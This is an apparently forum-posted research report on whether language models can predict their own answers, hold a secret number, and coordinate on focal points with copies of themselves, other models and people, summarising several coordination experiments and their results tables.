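*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, tests whether models can predict their own answers without asking them for a prediction. In its Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice question it has already answered in another conversation. The prompt says the earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without revealing the earlier answer. To follow the instruction reliably, the model must infer what it would have answered. In a control version, the prompt says the answer was lost and asks the model to choose again, which shows how often the new wording alone changes an answer.

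Several models changed their answers more often than in the control version. The researchers could read the original probabilities for four of these models. When those four changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with the one third expected from picking at random among the three other options.

The models were therefore not just picking implausible answers. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 gave answers with higher entropy in the game than before, so they may have changed answers only because they chose less consistently. Entropy fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which makes this explanation unlikely for them. The questions also had correct answers, so the game is only indirect evidence about choices between equally good options.

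### Has a model that "thought of a number" chosen one?

A model could easily predict its own choice if it could make the choice in advance and remember it. Models often claim to do this when a user asks them to think of a number and keep it secret. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*.

The researchers asked each model to think of a number from 1 to 10. After the model acknowledged the request, they asked whether it was one particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, using a new conversation each time. A model that had chosen a number would say yes to exactly one of the ten, so its ten rates of "yes" should add up to about one. For 11 of the 17 models, the rates added up to less than 0.05, which means these models said no almost every time, whichever number they were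 asked about.

A total close to one doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number. For numbers from 1 to 10, the "yes" rates of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o added up to 1.09, including 60.5% for 7, 20% for 6 and 12.5% for 8. But the total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence. The model still said "yes" most often to 7, which suggests that the usual preference for 7 can affect answers to yes-or-no questions even if the model hasn't chosen a number.

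The same study includes a longer game with up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, and in only 21% when the prompt named the object at every step. The lack of a fixed choice alone therefore can't explain most of its contradictions.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is unavoidable for a model that can use only the visible conversation. Suppose the model writes that it has chosen a secret word, and both "cat" and "dog" still fit the conversation. If the player guesses the letter C, the right reply depends on which word is the secret. But the model computes its reply from the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its probabilities for the reply are also the same and can't be right for both words.

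The researchers tested this by splitting games of Hangman into several continuations after four turns. In one, they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret word was a particular word that still fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives. The table shows how often each model passed in 50 games.

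| Model | Visible conversation only | All earlier reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

These models can keep a secret number if they write it somewhere private and can read it later. Otherwise, a model chooses its number only when it names it. If the example model were asked for its number in two continuations of the same conversation, and answered with its usual probabilities, the two answers would match only 42% of the time.

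*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a deployed assistant could store such a number. The network's weights don't change during a conversation, and the cache of earlier computation contains only what follows from the text the network has processed. Hidden reasoning could hold the number, but many systems delete that reasoning after each turn. Newer Claude models keep it by default, so they could remember a number if they wrote one there.

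In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice, in which it had to choose a secret five-digit number and score their guesses. In every game, it said it had chosen a number but contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but it rejected that guess. When the researchers finally asked for the number, in four games it named one that contradicted most of its earlier answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten.

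Consistent answers wouldn't have proved that a number existed either. Before each reply, a player without a number could pick one at random from those that fit its earlier replies and score the guess against it. Its games would look the same as those of a player who had chosen at the start. In simulations, both kinds of game took 5.92 guesses on average. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore propose that a separate program draw the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, but the guesser can use it at the end to check that the number never changed.

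## Choosing the same or a different option without communicating

When a model predicts how it would answer a prompt, the prediction doesn't affect the answer. Two copies trying to make the same choice instead face a coordination problem, because the best choice for each depends on what the other chooses. If each expects the other to answer 7, both should answer 7, but the same is true of every other number.

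Sometimes two players need to make different choices. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI agents to screen the same job applicants. Each agent can focus on the applicants' CVs or on their letters, which are equally informative. Under the example's assumptions, 73% of each firm's workers are highly productive if the agents focus on different sources. If both focus on the same source, they make the same mistakes, and the share falls to 69%.

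### Meeting without a plan

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960) describes a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed on a place to meet. He can't simply work out where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They will probably meet only if some place seems obvious to both of them.

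Schelling tried similar puzzles on what he calls an unscientific sample of people. In the simplest, two partners each name heads or tails and win a prize if they name the same one. Heads was chosen by 36 people and tails by 6. Two of these people picked at random would match 75% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone flipped a coin.

In another puzzle, people had to meet someone in New York City without knowing where or when. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When Schelling asked people to write the same positive number as everyone else, two-fifths wrote 1.

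Options like these are called Schelling points or focal points. According to Schelling, a focal point has to be prominent and usually also unique. He gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Schelling and two college friends solved a problem of this kind on a drive across the United States, after losing one of the group for a while in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon separately working out where they would meet if it happened again in another city, and all three chose the main post office. They had looked for a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to and that public transport reaches. The town hall and the main police station also qualified, but the friends already planned to collect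 letters from home at main post offices along the way.

A focal point also depends on who is choosing. In an interview with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling tells the post office story and explains why so many people chose Grand Central. Many of the people he asked in the 1950s were Yale students. Most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. Schelling's later students almost never gave that answer.

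### Why equilibrium reasoning can't settle the choice

In matching pennies, a player who finds the Nash equilibrium knows how to play. Schelling's version of heads or tails has several equilibria, because both players win when they match. If both name heads or both name tails, neither gains by switching. Flipping coins is also an equilibrium, but the players then match only half the time. Matching on heads is worth the same as matching on tails, so the payoffs give players no reason to prefer either.

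The number of equilibria grows with the number of options. If two players want to match and have n options, there are n equilibria in which both name the same fixed option. If they want to differ, there are n(n − 1) equilibria with fixed choices. For the months of the year, there are 12 ways to match and 132 ways to differ.

Ballestero and colleagues prove that only one strategy would stay the same if someone renamed all the options, which is to choose uniformly at random. Suppose the partner picks option i with probability q_i. A player who chooses uniformly matches the partner with probability

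Σ (1/n) q_i = 1/n

A player who chooses uniformly among n options has a 1/n chance of matching their partner and an (n − 1)/n chance of differing, whatever the partner does, because the partner's probabilities q_i add up to one. No strategy can guarantee a higher success rate for either goal, since the partner might also be choosing uniformly. With 12 months, the guaranteed rates are about 8% for matching and 92% for differing.

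For identical copies of a model, matching can be easy and differing hard, the opposite of what this reasoning suggests. Given the same prompt, two copies agree with probability Σ p², where p is the probability the model assigns to each option. If the model is deterministic, this sum equals one and the copies always match.

Two copies of a model with the same prompt can differ at most (n − 1)/n of the time, because the probability that they match, Σ p², is never less than 1/n. For heads or tails, that limit is half the time. Two people could always succeed by agreeing beforehand that one will name heads and the other tails. Identical copies with identical prompts have no way to take different roles, so only the sampler's random draws can make their answers differ.

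Reasoning about the partner can therefore help copies of a model match but hurt when they need to differ. Copies of the example model from earlier match 42% of the time when they simply pick. If each copy identifies 7 as the most likely answer and chooses it, they always match. But if the goal is to differ, and each copy rejects 7 as too obvious and chooses 4, they also always match, whereas they would have differed 58% of the time by simply picking.

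### Three ways an option can stand out

The payoffs give players no reason to prefer one option over another, so they have to use what the options mean to them. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested how people do this by comparing the answers people give when simply picking with those they give when trying to match a partner. An option can stand out in three ways.

Primary salience is what comes to a player's own mind. Someone who answers 7 because it came to mind is relying on primary salience, and two players who do this may match without trying to. Secondary salience is what a player expects to come to the partner's mind. A player whose own favourite is 42 might answer 7 because most people think of 7.

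An option has Schelling salience if it stands out as a solution to the task, whether or not anyone would have picked it otherwise. For example, few people think of 1 when they want an arbitrary number, but it stands out because it is the smallest positive whole number.

Secondary and Schelling salience roughly correspond to two theories of human coordination listed in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). In cognitive hierarchy theory, players differ in how many steps ahead they think. Players at the lowest level pick without considering what others will pick, and players one level up respond to what they expect the lowest-level players to pick. In team reasoning, players ask which rule would work best if both of them followed it.

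The two are hard to tell apart from choices alone, since both can lead to the same answer. Either is easier to separate from primary salience, by changing the goal while keeping the question the same. Ballestero and colleagues did this with language models. They call the similarity of answers without any goal "primary monoculture", meaning shared habit. They call the change in similarity that a goal produces "strategic monoculture", meaning coordination.

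### Sixteen models and 301 people

The experiment took place in November 2025 and used 12 open questions, which asked for an athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. Because the questions listed no options, a model couldn't favour an answer for being first in a list.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the picking condition, 105 people only had to give valid answers. In the matching condition, 99 people tried to give the same answers as a randomly chosen partner, and in the differing condition, 97 people tried to give different ones. Everyone received $1 and could earn a $1 bonus, which in the matching and differing conditions depended on how the pair answered one of the questions. Participants had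 to pass a quiz about the rules, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from consulting a language model.

The researchers also asked each of 16 models every question 50 times per condition, in independent calls, for a total of 28,800 answers. In the matching condition, they told the model that another language model was choosing at the same time and that both would be rewarded only if their answers were the same. In the differing condition, the reward required different answers. The models received no actual reward.

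The table shows the average agreement rate over the 12 questions. A high rate means success in the matching condition and failure in the differing one.

| Pair | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model gave the same answer more often when simply picking than people did when trying to match. Both models and people agreed more often when trying to match and less often when trying to differ. When trying to match, copies succeeded far more often than people, but they failed to differ 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

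Part of this gap arises because copies are identical and people aren't, so two different models are a fairer comparison with two people. Different models still matched more often than people did. When trying to differ, they failed 8% of the time, which was twice as often as people but far less often than copies.

The averages hide large differences between models. Here are the agreement rates for copies of each one:

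| Model | Picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 66% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 65% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 81% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 59% | 74% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% |
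| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 70% | 23% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 65% | 12% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 35% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 28% | 40% | 12% |

Ten of the models are reasoning models, and their agreement rates changed more with the goal. On average, they agreed 51% of the time when picking, 71% when trying to match and 17% when trying to differ. For the other six models, the averages were 70%, 76% and 44%. Written reasoning may help a model work out what the goal requires. It also adds many random draws before the answer, which could lead two copies of a model to different answers even if their reasoning were poor.

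### Telling coordination from shared habit

On some questions, copies match almost entirely because they habitually give the same common answers, not because they are trying to match. When the models were simply picking a car manufacturer, 92% of their answers were Toyota. That left little room for improvement, and the share rose to 98% when they were trying to match. Pairs of models that agreed more when picking also tended to agree more in the other two conditions.

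The number question gives the clearest evidence against the objection. When the models were picking, 37% of the answers were 7 and 33% were 42, while 1 came fourth with 5.8%. When they were trying to match, 78.8% of the answers were 1, and 7 fell to 14%. Two answers drawn at random from all the models would agree about 26% of the time when picking and 65% when trying to match. Models that only followed their usual habits would have kept answering 7 and 42.

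The models' choices of letters changed in a similar way. E rose from 8% of answers to 50%, probably because it is the most common letter in English text. But A, the first letter of the alphabet, also rose, from 27% to 46%. The models were therefore split almost evenly between two reasonable choices, and two players who choose different letters fail to match.

Looking for a better answer can even reduce agreement between models. Models chose LeBron James 68% of the time when simply asked to pick an athlete, but only 37% of the time when they were trying to match. Lionel Messi rose from 14% to 34%, and Cristiano Ronaldo and Michael Jordan also gained. By the same calculation as for numbers, agreement across all the models' answers fell from about 49% to 29%.

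For this reason, subtracting the picking rate from the matching rate doesn't measure how much a model coordinates. A model can switch from one favourite to another, as many did with numbers, and the two rates may still be close. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself 89% of the time when picking and 79% when trying to match. On average, 50 calls produced 1.6 different answers to a question when it was picking and 2.1 when it was trying to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also agreed with themselves slightly less when trying to match.

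A difference between the prompts may explain some of these falls. The researchers told the models to think thoroughly in the matching and differing conditions, but not in the picking condition. When they later repeated the picking condition with that instruction on the 14 models still available, the agreement rate for copies fell from 57% to 45%, so thinking without a goal makes answers more varied. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no reasoning in the original picking condition, but it did in the matching condition.

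This check also changes the size of the main effects. For the same 14 models, agreement rose from 45% to about 73% when the goal was to match, nearly twice the rise in the original comparison. It fell from 45% to 26% when the goal was to differ, a much smaller fall than in the original comparison.

Gemma 3 27B's agreement rate was 92% or 93% in every condition, and 50 calls gave fewer than two different answers per question on average. Its high rate when told to match is therefore no evidence of coordination. The similar rate when it was told to differ doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect, because every copy could have avoided the common answers and given the same unusual one. The temperature of 0.5 probably made the answers even more uniform.

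Copies of a model can match without strong habits. Copies of DeepSeek 70B agreed only 37% of the time when picking without trying to match, about half as often as copies of Phi-4. When trying to match, they agreed 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Phi-4.

Another way to rule out habit is to change which answer is correct. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests isolated copies of a model on pairs of words. Each word serves once as the target and once as the distractor, so a copy that always favours one word or one position succeeds on one pass and fails on the other. Success on both passes could still come from a broader habit. The paper suggests that isolated copies probably succeed by relying on tendencies they share from training, much as people rely on shared focal points.

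The same doubt applies to the number 1. Books and articles about Schelling's puzzles are common, so a model may have learned from them that 1 is the usual answer. It would still be responding to the goal of matching, since it doesn't give that answer when asked only to pick a number, but it wouldn't need to think about its partner. The choices show that most of the models change their answers in order to match, but not how they find the new ones.

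These results also apply only to copies that have seen none of each other's choices. *More than Independent* (2026) calls what stands out in this situation "default salience" and contrasts it with precedent, which is what others have visibly done. Precedent becomes important when many copies share a workspace.

### What the models wrote before answering

The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of how they found their answers. Ballestero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort each text into one of eight categories, such as primary, secondary or Schelling salience, choosing something obscure, and randomising. They didn't tell Gemini which model had written a text or in which condition.

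In the picking condition, most texts either mentioned no strategy or described choosing whatever came to mind first. In the matching condition, secondary and Schelling salience were the most common categories. When the models were trying to differ, most texts were about finding an obscure answer, or one that others looking for an obscure answer would miss. A separate analysis compared the meaning of 227,907 sentences with sample sentences for each strategy and had similar results.

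The models also wrote more when they had a goal. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 11 sentences per answer when picking, 68 when trying to match and 179 when trying to differ.

The judge's assessment of the reasoning is weaker evidence than the choices. The judge could often have guessed the condition, since a model that is trying to match will usually mention it, and several models provide only a summary of their reasoning. The reasoning also changed much more than the choices. The share of texts with a strategy suited to the goal rose by 68 percentage points in both the matching and the differing conditions, while agreement rose by only 14 points in the matching condition and fell by 31 in the differing condition.

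Coordination also doesn't require written reasoning. GPT-4o wrote almost no reasoning in any condition, yet its agreement rate rose from 54% when it was just picking an option to 74% when it was trying to match.

### Why copies fail to differ

The models usually described a sensible strategy for choosing differently, so misunderstanding the task can't explain most of their failures. They could also produce many alternatives. When asked to list 100 valid answers, most models came close on most topics, and nearly all could name every letter and month.

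A likelier cause is that copies looking for an unusual answer tend to pick the same one. When the goal was to differ, 30% of answers to the month question across all the models were September, compared with about 8% for each month under a uniform choice. Pentagon made up 20% of the shapes. An answer that is unusual among people or in ordinary text can still be a common choice for models trying to avoid obvious answers.

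In theory, copies of a model could avoid choosing the same option by randomising, but models randomise badly without outside help. To test whether a list would make randomising easier, the researchers showed each of 14 models a list it had written and told it to select one item uniformly at random.

| How the two players chose | Two copies agree | Two different models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both followed the ordinary prompt for differing | 26% | 8% |
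| Both selected at random from a list | 12% | 3% |
| One followed the prompt, the other selected from a list | 4% | 3% |

Copies failed less than half as often when they selected from a list, but their selections were still far from uniform. If both copies had the same full list for every question and selected uniformly at random, they would agree only about 2% of the time on average, mostly on months and letters.

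Copies did best when only one of them used a list, failing 4% of the time, the same rate as people. The two copies were following different instructions, so they had different output distributions and were less likely to give the same answer. But someone has to decide beforehand which copy gets which instruction, and the copies in the main experiment had no way to do this.

The researchers ran ten of the models at the highest and lowest temperatures each one allowed. As the theory predicts, copies agreed less at the highest temperature and more at the lowest, in all three conditions. Raising the temperature to help copies differ will therefore make them worse at matching. Even at these extremes, people remained better than models at differing and worse at matching.

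Giving the copies different personas also reduced agreement. For each of 50 participants in the human experiment, the researchers wrote a persona with the same age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, and told the models to answer as that person. This made the models' answers more like people's, but copies were still much worse than people at choosing different options. When two different models were paired, personas didn't help them choose different options and made them worse at choosing the same one.

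In the main experiment, the researchers told each model that its partner was "another LLM". In a further test, they told it that its partner was a person using an identical copy of it. This should help, because a copy is likely to reason the same way. A model trying to match can then use its first idea of a good solution. When the goal is to differ, any fixed answer is likely to fail, however obscure, because the copy will probably choose it too.

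The models' reasoning did change. When trying to match, they wrote more about options that stand out as solutions and less about what the partner would think of first. When trying to differ, they wrote more about randomising. But agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points when they were trying to match and fell by only 2.0 when they were trying to differ. Telling the models that the partner was simply another person had similarly small effects. Agreement rose by 0.9 points for matching, which could be chance, and by 1.2 points for differing, which means the models did slightly worse at that task.

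## Coordinating with people and with other models

Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models trying to match succeed more often than two people do. But a model and a person might fail to match, because people could agree on one answer and models on another. Models from different developers could also settle on different answers.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares more than 20 models with the participants in an experiment that Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010. The experiment used 14 questions in Amsterdam and another 14 in Nottingham, each with a short list of options. In the "pick" version, people chose an option. In the "guess" version, they predicted a random partner's choice, and in the "coordinate" version, partners tried to choose the same option.

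The main analysis covers seven open models: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. The researchers asked each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. They multiplied the agreement rate by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

| Questions and version | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
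|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People scored 0.73 and 0.98 higher when they tried to match than when they picked without that goal. The models scored only 0.15 to 0.29 higher. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from shared habits, while people agreed mainly because they adapted their choices to the goal.

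Some of those habits concern an option's position in the list. A model that always chose the first option would score about 1.6 on a five-option question if the three orders began with different options, and more if any two began with the same one. Even 1.6 is well above people's scores for picking.

The table also combines only models from the same family, which agree with each other more often than unrelated models do. When the researchers pooled all seven models, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

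### Answers that stand out to people but not to models

The models had trouble with several questions where people found the answer obvious. One Nottingham question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, which means two of them chosen at random would agree about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they weren't trying to match.

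Another question listed Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first. For the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, while models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

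To look for a general pattern, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the options by what might make them stand out: being the only one with some property, the only one without it, in the middle, or the largest or smallest. They compared people's choices with those of GPT-OSS-120B. On the Nottingham questions, people used most of these cues, but GPT-OSS-120B concentrated on central options. On the Amsterdam questions, where models coordinated about as well as people, it spread its choices more evenly across the cues.

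A preference for the middle option helps two models coordinate if they share it, but it doesn't lead them to choose Saturday night or money. The evidence for this preference is fairly loose because GPT-5.2 labeled the central options, and it isn't obvious which of champagne, chocolate and money is the middle one.

More reasoning didn't help the GPT-OSS models on these questions. The larger one often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway, even though the options were listed in random order.

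### Prompts that improved coordination

The researchers tried three changes to the prompt. In the first, they told the model to choose as a person from Amsterdam or Nottingham would. In the second, they recommended the option most different from the rest. In the third, they explained the four cues and told the model to use them. The table shows the scores when the goal was to match.

| Prompt | Amsterdam, Llama | Amsterdam, Qwen | Nottingham, Llama | Nottingham, Qwen |
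|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Local culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Most different option | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Four cues | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

Only the culture prompt raised all four scores. On the question about times of the week, it made nearly every answer Saturday night and raised the score to 4.74. But it changed two things at once. It described the partner as a person from the same city, whereas the ordinary prompt described another language model. The culture prompt could also make a model rely too much on local history. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

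A high score among models doesn't mean they would match people. On the question with four US states and Ontario, the "most different" prompt made Ontario the models' usual answer, since it is in Canada. The models scored 2.86 when trying to match, almost the same as people's 2.88, but people had agreed on Florida.

The most direct test compared a sample of people's answers with a sample that combined answers from people and GPT-OSS-120B. With the ordinary prompt, the coordination score was 0.87 lower in the mixed sample on the Nottingham questions and 0.54 lower on the Amsterdam questions. The culture prompt reduced these differences to 0.49 and 0.09.

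The Nottingham result suggests that a person and the model matched about as often as they would by choosing at random, or less often. If half the mixed sample came from each group, a quarter of its pairs were two people, a quarter were two model answers, and half were one of each. People alone scored 2.18, and the mixed sample scored about 1.31. The pairs of people contributed 2.18/4 = 0.545 to the mixed score, and the pairs of model answers contributed at least 0.25, because even random choice scores 1. The person–model pairs therefore contributed at most 0.515. Since they were half of all pairs, their own score was at most 1.03.

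### Dividing disks with a person

People and models did much better together in a game that depends on distance. In the Bargaining Table, two players have squares on a nine-by-nine board with several disks of different values. Each player privately assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. With five disks, there are 32 ways to agree completely, and in each of them neither player can gain by changing only their own assignments. An obvious rule is to give each disk to the player with the nearest square.

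The researchers tested models against the recorded choices of university students. Pairs of students earned an average total of 51.5 points over the games. When GPT-OSS replaced one student, the total was about 61, whichever side it took. A program that gave each disk to the nearest player raised the totals to 66 and 76. A program that claimed every disk for itself lowered the total to between 25 and 30.

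Model size affected people's earnings much more than the models' own. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each earned about 28.5 points, but people earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. Telling the smaller model to anticipate the other player's moves raised the person's earnings to 26.4 and lowered the model's to 24.3. The same instruction made little difference with the larger model.

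### Finding missing hikers

The search-and-rescue test is less like a coordination task, since a lost hiker may not be trying to match anyone's guess. It used 65 real incidents. For each one, a model received a terrain map centred on the place where the search began and predicted where searchers would find the hiker. Four versions of the prompt highlighted how people move and features such as trail junctions, streams and shorelines.

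Across all incidents, the best of these prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It helped more when the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature. In the 36 incidents that GPT-5.5 classified this way, the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified only 19 incidents this way, and the average error in those fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres. In the other incidents, the added instructions usually made predictions worse.

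A search team couldn't use this result directly, because the two models sorted the incidents with the hiker's true location marked on the map. A team wouldn't have that location, so it wouldn't know in advance when to use the prompt.

### Models from different developers

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a forum post, describes an informal test of five reasoning models from different companies. Each model answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible four. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 averaged 1.71, DeepSeek-R1 1.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.64. On average, a pair of models matched on about 43% of the prompts.

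All five models answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four named Springfield as a minor American town. But when asked for an animal, Grok answered llama and the other four split between dog and cat. Asked for an AI model, Grok named itself. For "a rich man", no two models gave the same answer, partly because some treated the prompt as a phrase to complete.

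Each model answered each prompt only once, so the differences between their scores are too small to rank them. There was no human comparison. The models also never answered the prompts without the instruction to match, so they might have agreed on 7, the usual favourite in this range, even without that instruction.

A much larger comparison gives less direct evidence. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Six of the games measured coordination, and one of those was a focal-point game. Every model's coordination rate over the six games was between 62% and 85%, with no systematic difference between developers. Cooperation rates varied more, from 1.5% to 71.5%, and changed between generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in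 Google's.

The ability to coordinate therefore seems more stable across models than the willingness to cooperate. But two models with the same coordination rate may favour different options. Players could also see the earlier rounds of a game and adapt to each other, and the nine frontier models in the study played only against fixed programs. One of the six games, matching pennies, isn't a coordination game.

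### Self-play and cross-play

Agents may work well together only because they share a private convention. To check for this, researchers compare an agent's score in self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself or the agent it developed with, to its score in cross-play, where its partner was developed separately. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play as an easy test of whether a training method might produce agents that can cooperate with people. Zero-shot coordination means succeeding with a new partner without practising together or agreeing on a plan.

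Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, applied this comparison to language models. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can remove the wall for 5 points, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, but the players haven't agreed what the light means. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

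If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability c and always guesses, signalling earns an average of 10c − 10(1 − c). This is better than the guaranteed 5 only if c is above 75%. With a stranger, who is as likely to read the light one way as the other, Alice should remove the wall.

The researchers asked five models to write programs that could play both roles. They tested each program with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models.

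| Model that wrote the program | Self-play | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Nearly every program worked perfectly with itself, but the average with programs by other models was far below the guaranteed 5. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each used the same convention in all their programs. Claude often reversed its convention from one program to the next, although its score is based on only three pairs of programs.

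Many programs relied on alphabetical order, where "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but they applied it differently. Some put "on" first and used it for the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and used "off" for the cat. In German, the animals' order also changes, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Models that chose their moves directly, without writing a program, made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro found no reason to prefer either meaning of the light, but used "on" for the cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as naturally meaning the dog. Some models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob couldn't use it to work out which animal it was.

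Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. The model acted as if its copy would understand the signal, even though the signal had no consistent meaning.

### Shared principles and newer models

Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short set of principles for avoiding any convention that an equivalent one could replace. With these principles, four models from different developers earned exactly 5 points in every pairing when they chose moves directly. The programs' average score with other models rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

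However, the principles made models too cautious in a ten-round game where they could establish a convention in the early rounds and use it later. Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 95.8 to 50 because it took the safe option every round.

Newer models don't always make the safe choice without help. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at its highest setting, far less often than GPT-5.2.

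The results for programs changed much more. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) let newer models test and revise their programs before meeting a partner. The programs played only with copies of themselves during testing, but the instructions told the models to prepare for unfamiliar partners. The table gives scores for one version of Yokai, a cooperative card game, with a standard reinforcement-learning method in the first row for comparison.

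| Source of the player | Self-play | Cross-play between separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training in self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The programs performed almost as well when they played with a program from a separate run. They also worked well with programs written by models from other families. For the card game Hanabi, the researchers gave the models written conventions that human players use. The resulting programs were better than earlier methods at cooperating with a bot that follows the same conventions.

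The poor results for programs by older models no longer describe what the best models can do. Chirra and colleagues changed both the models and how the models worked, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. More capable models produced better programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the light suggest that being able to test and revise matters too.

### One obvious answer or several

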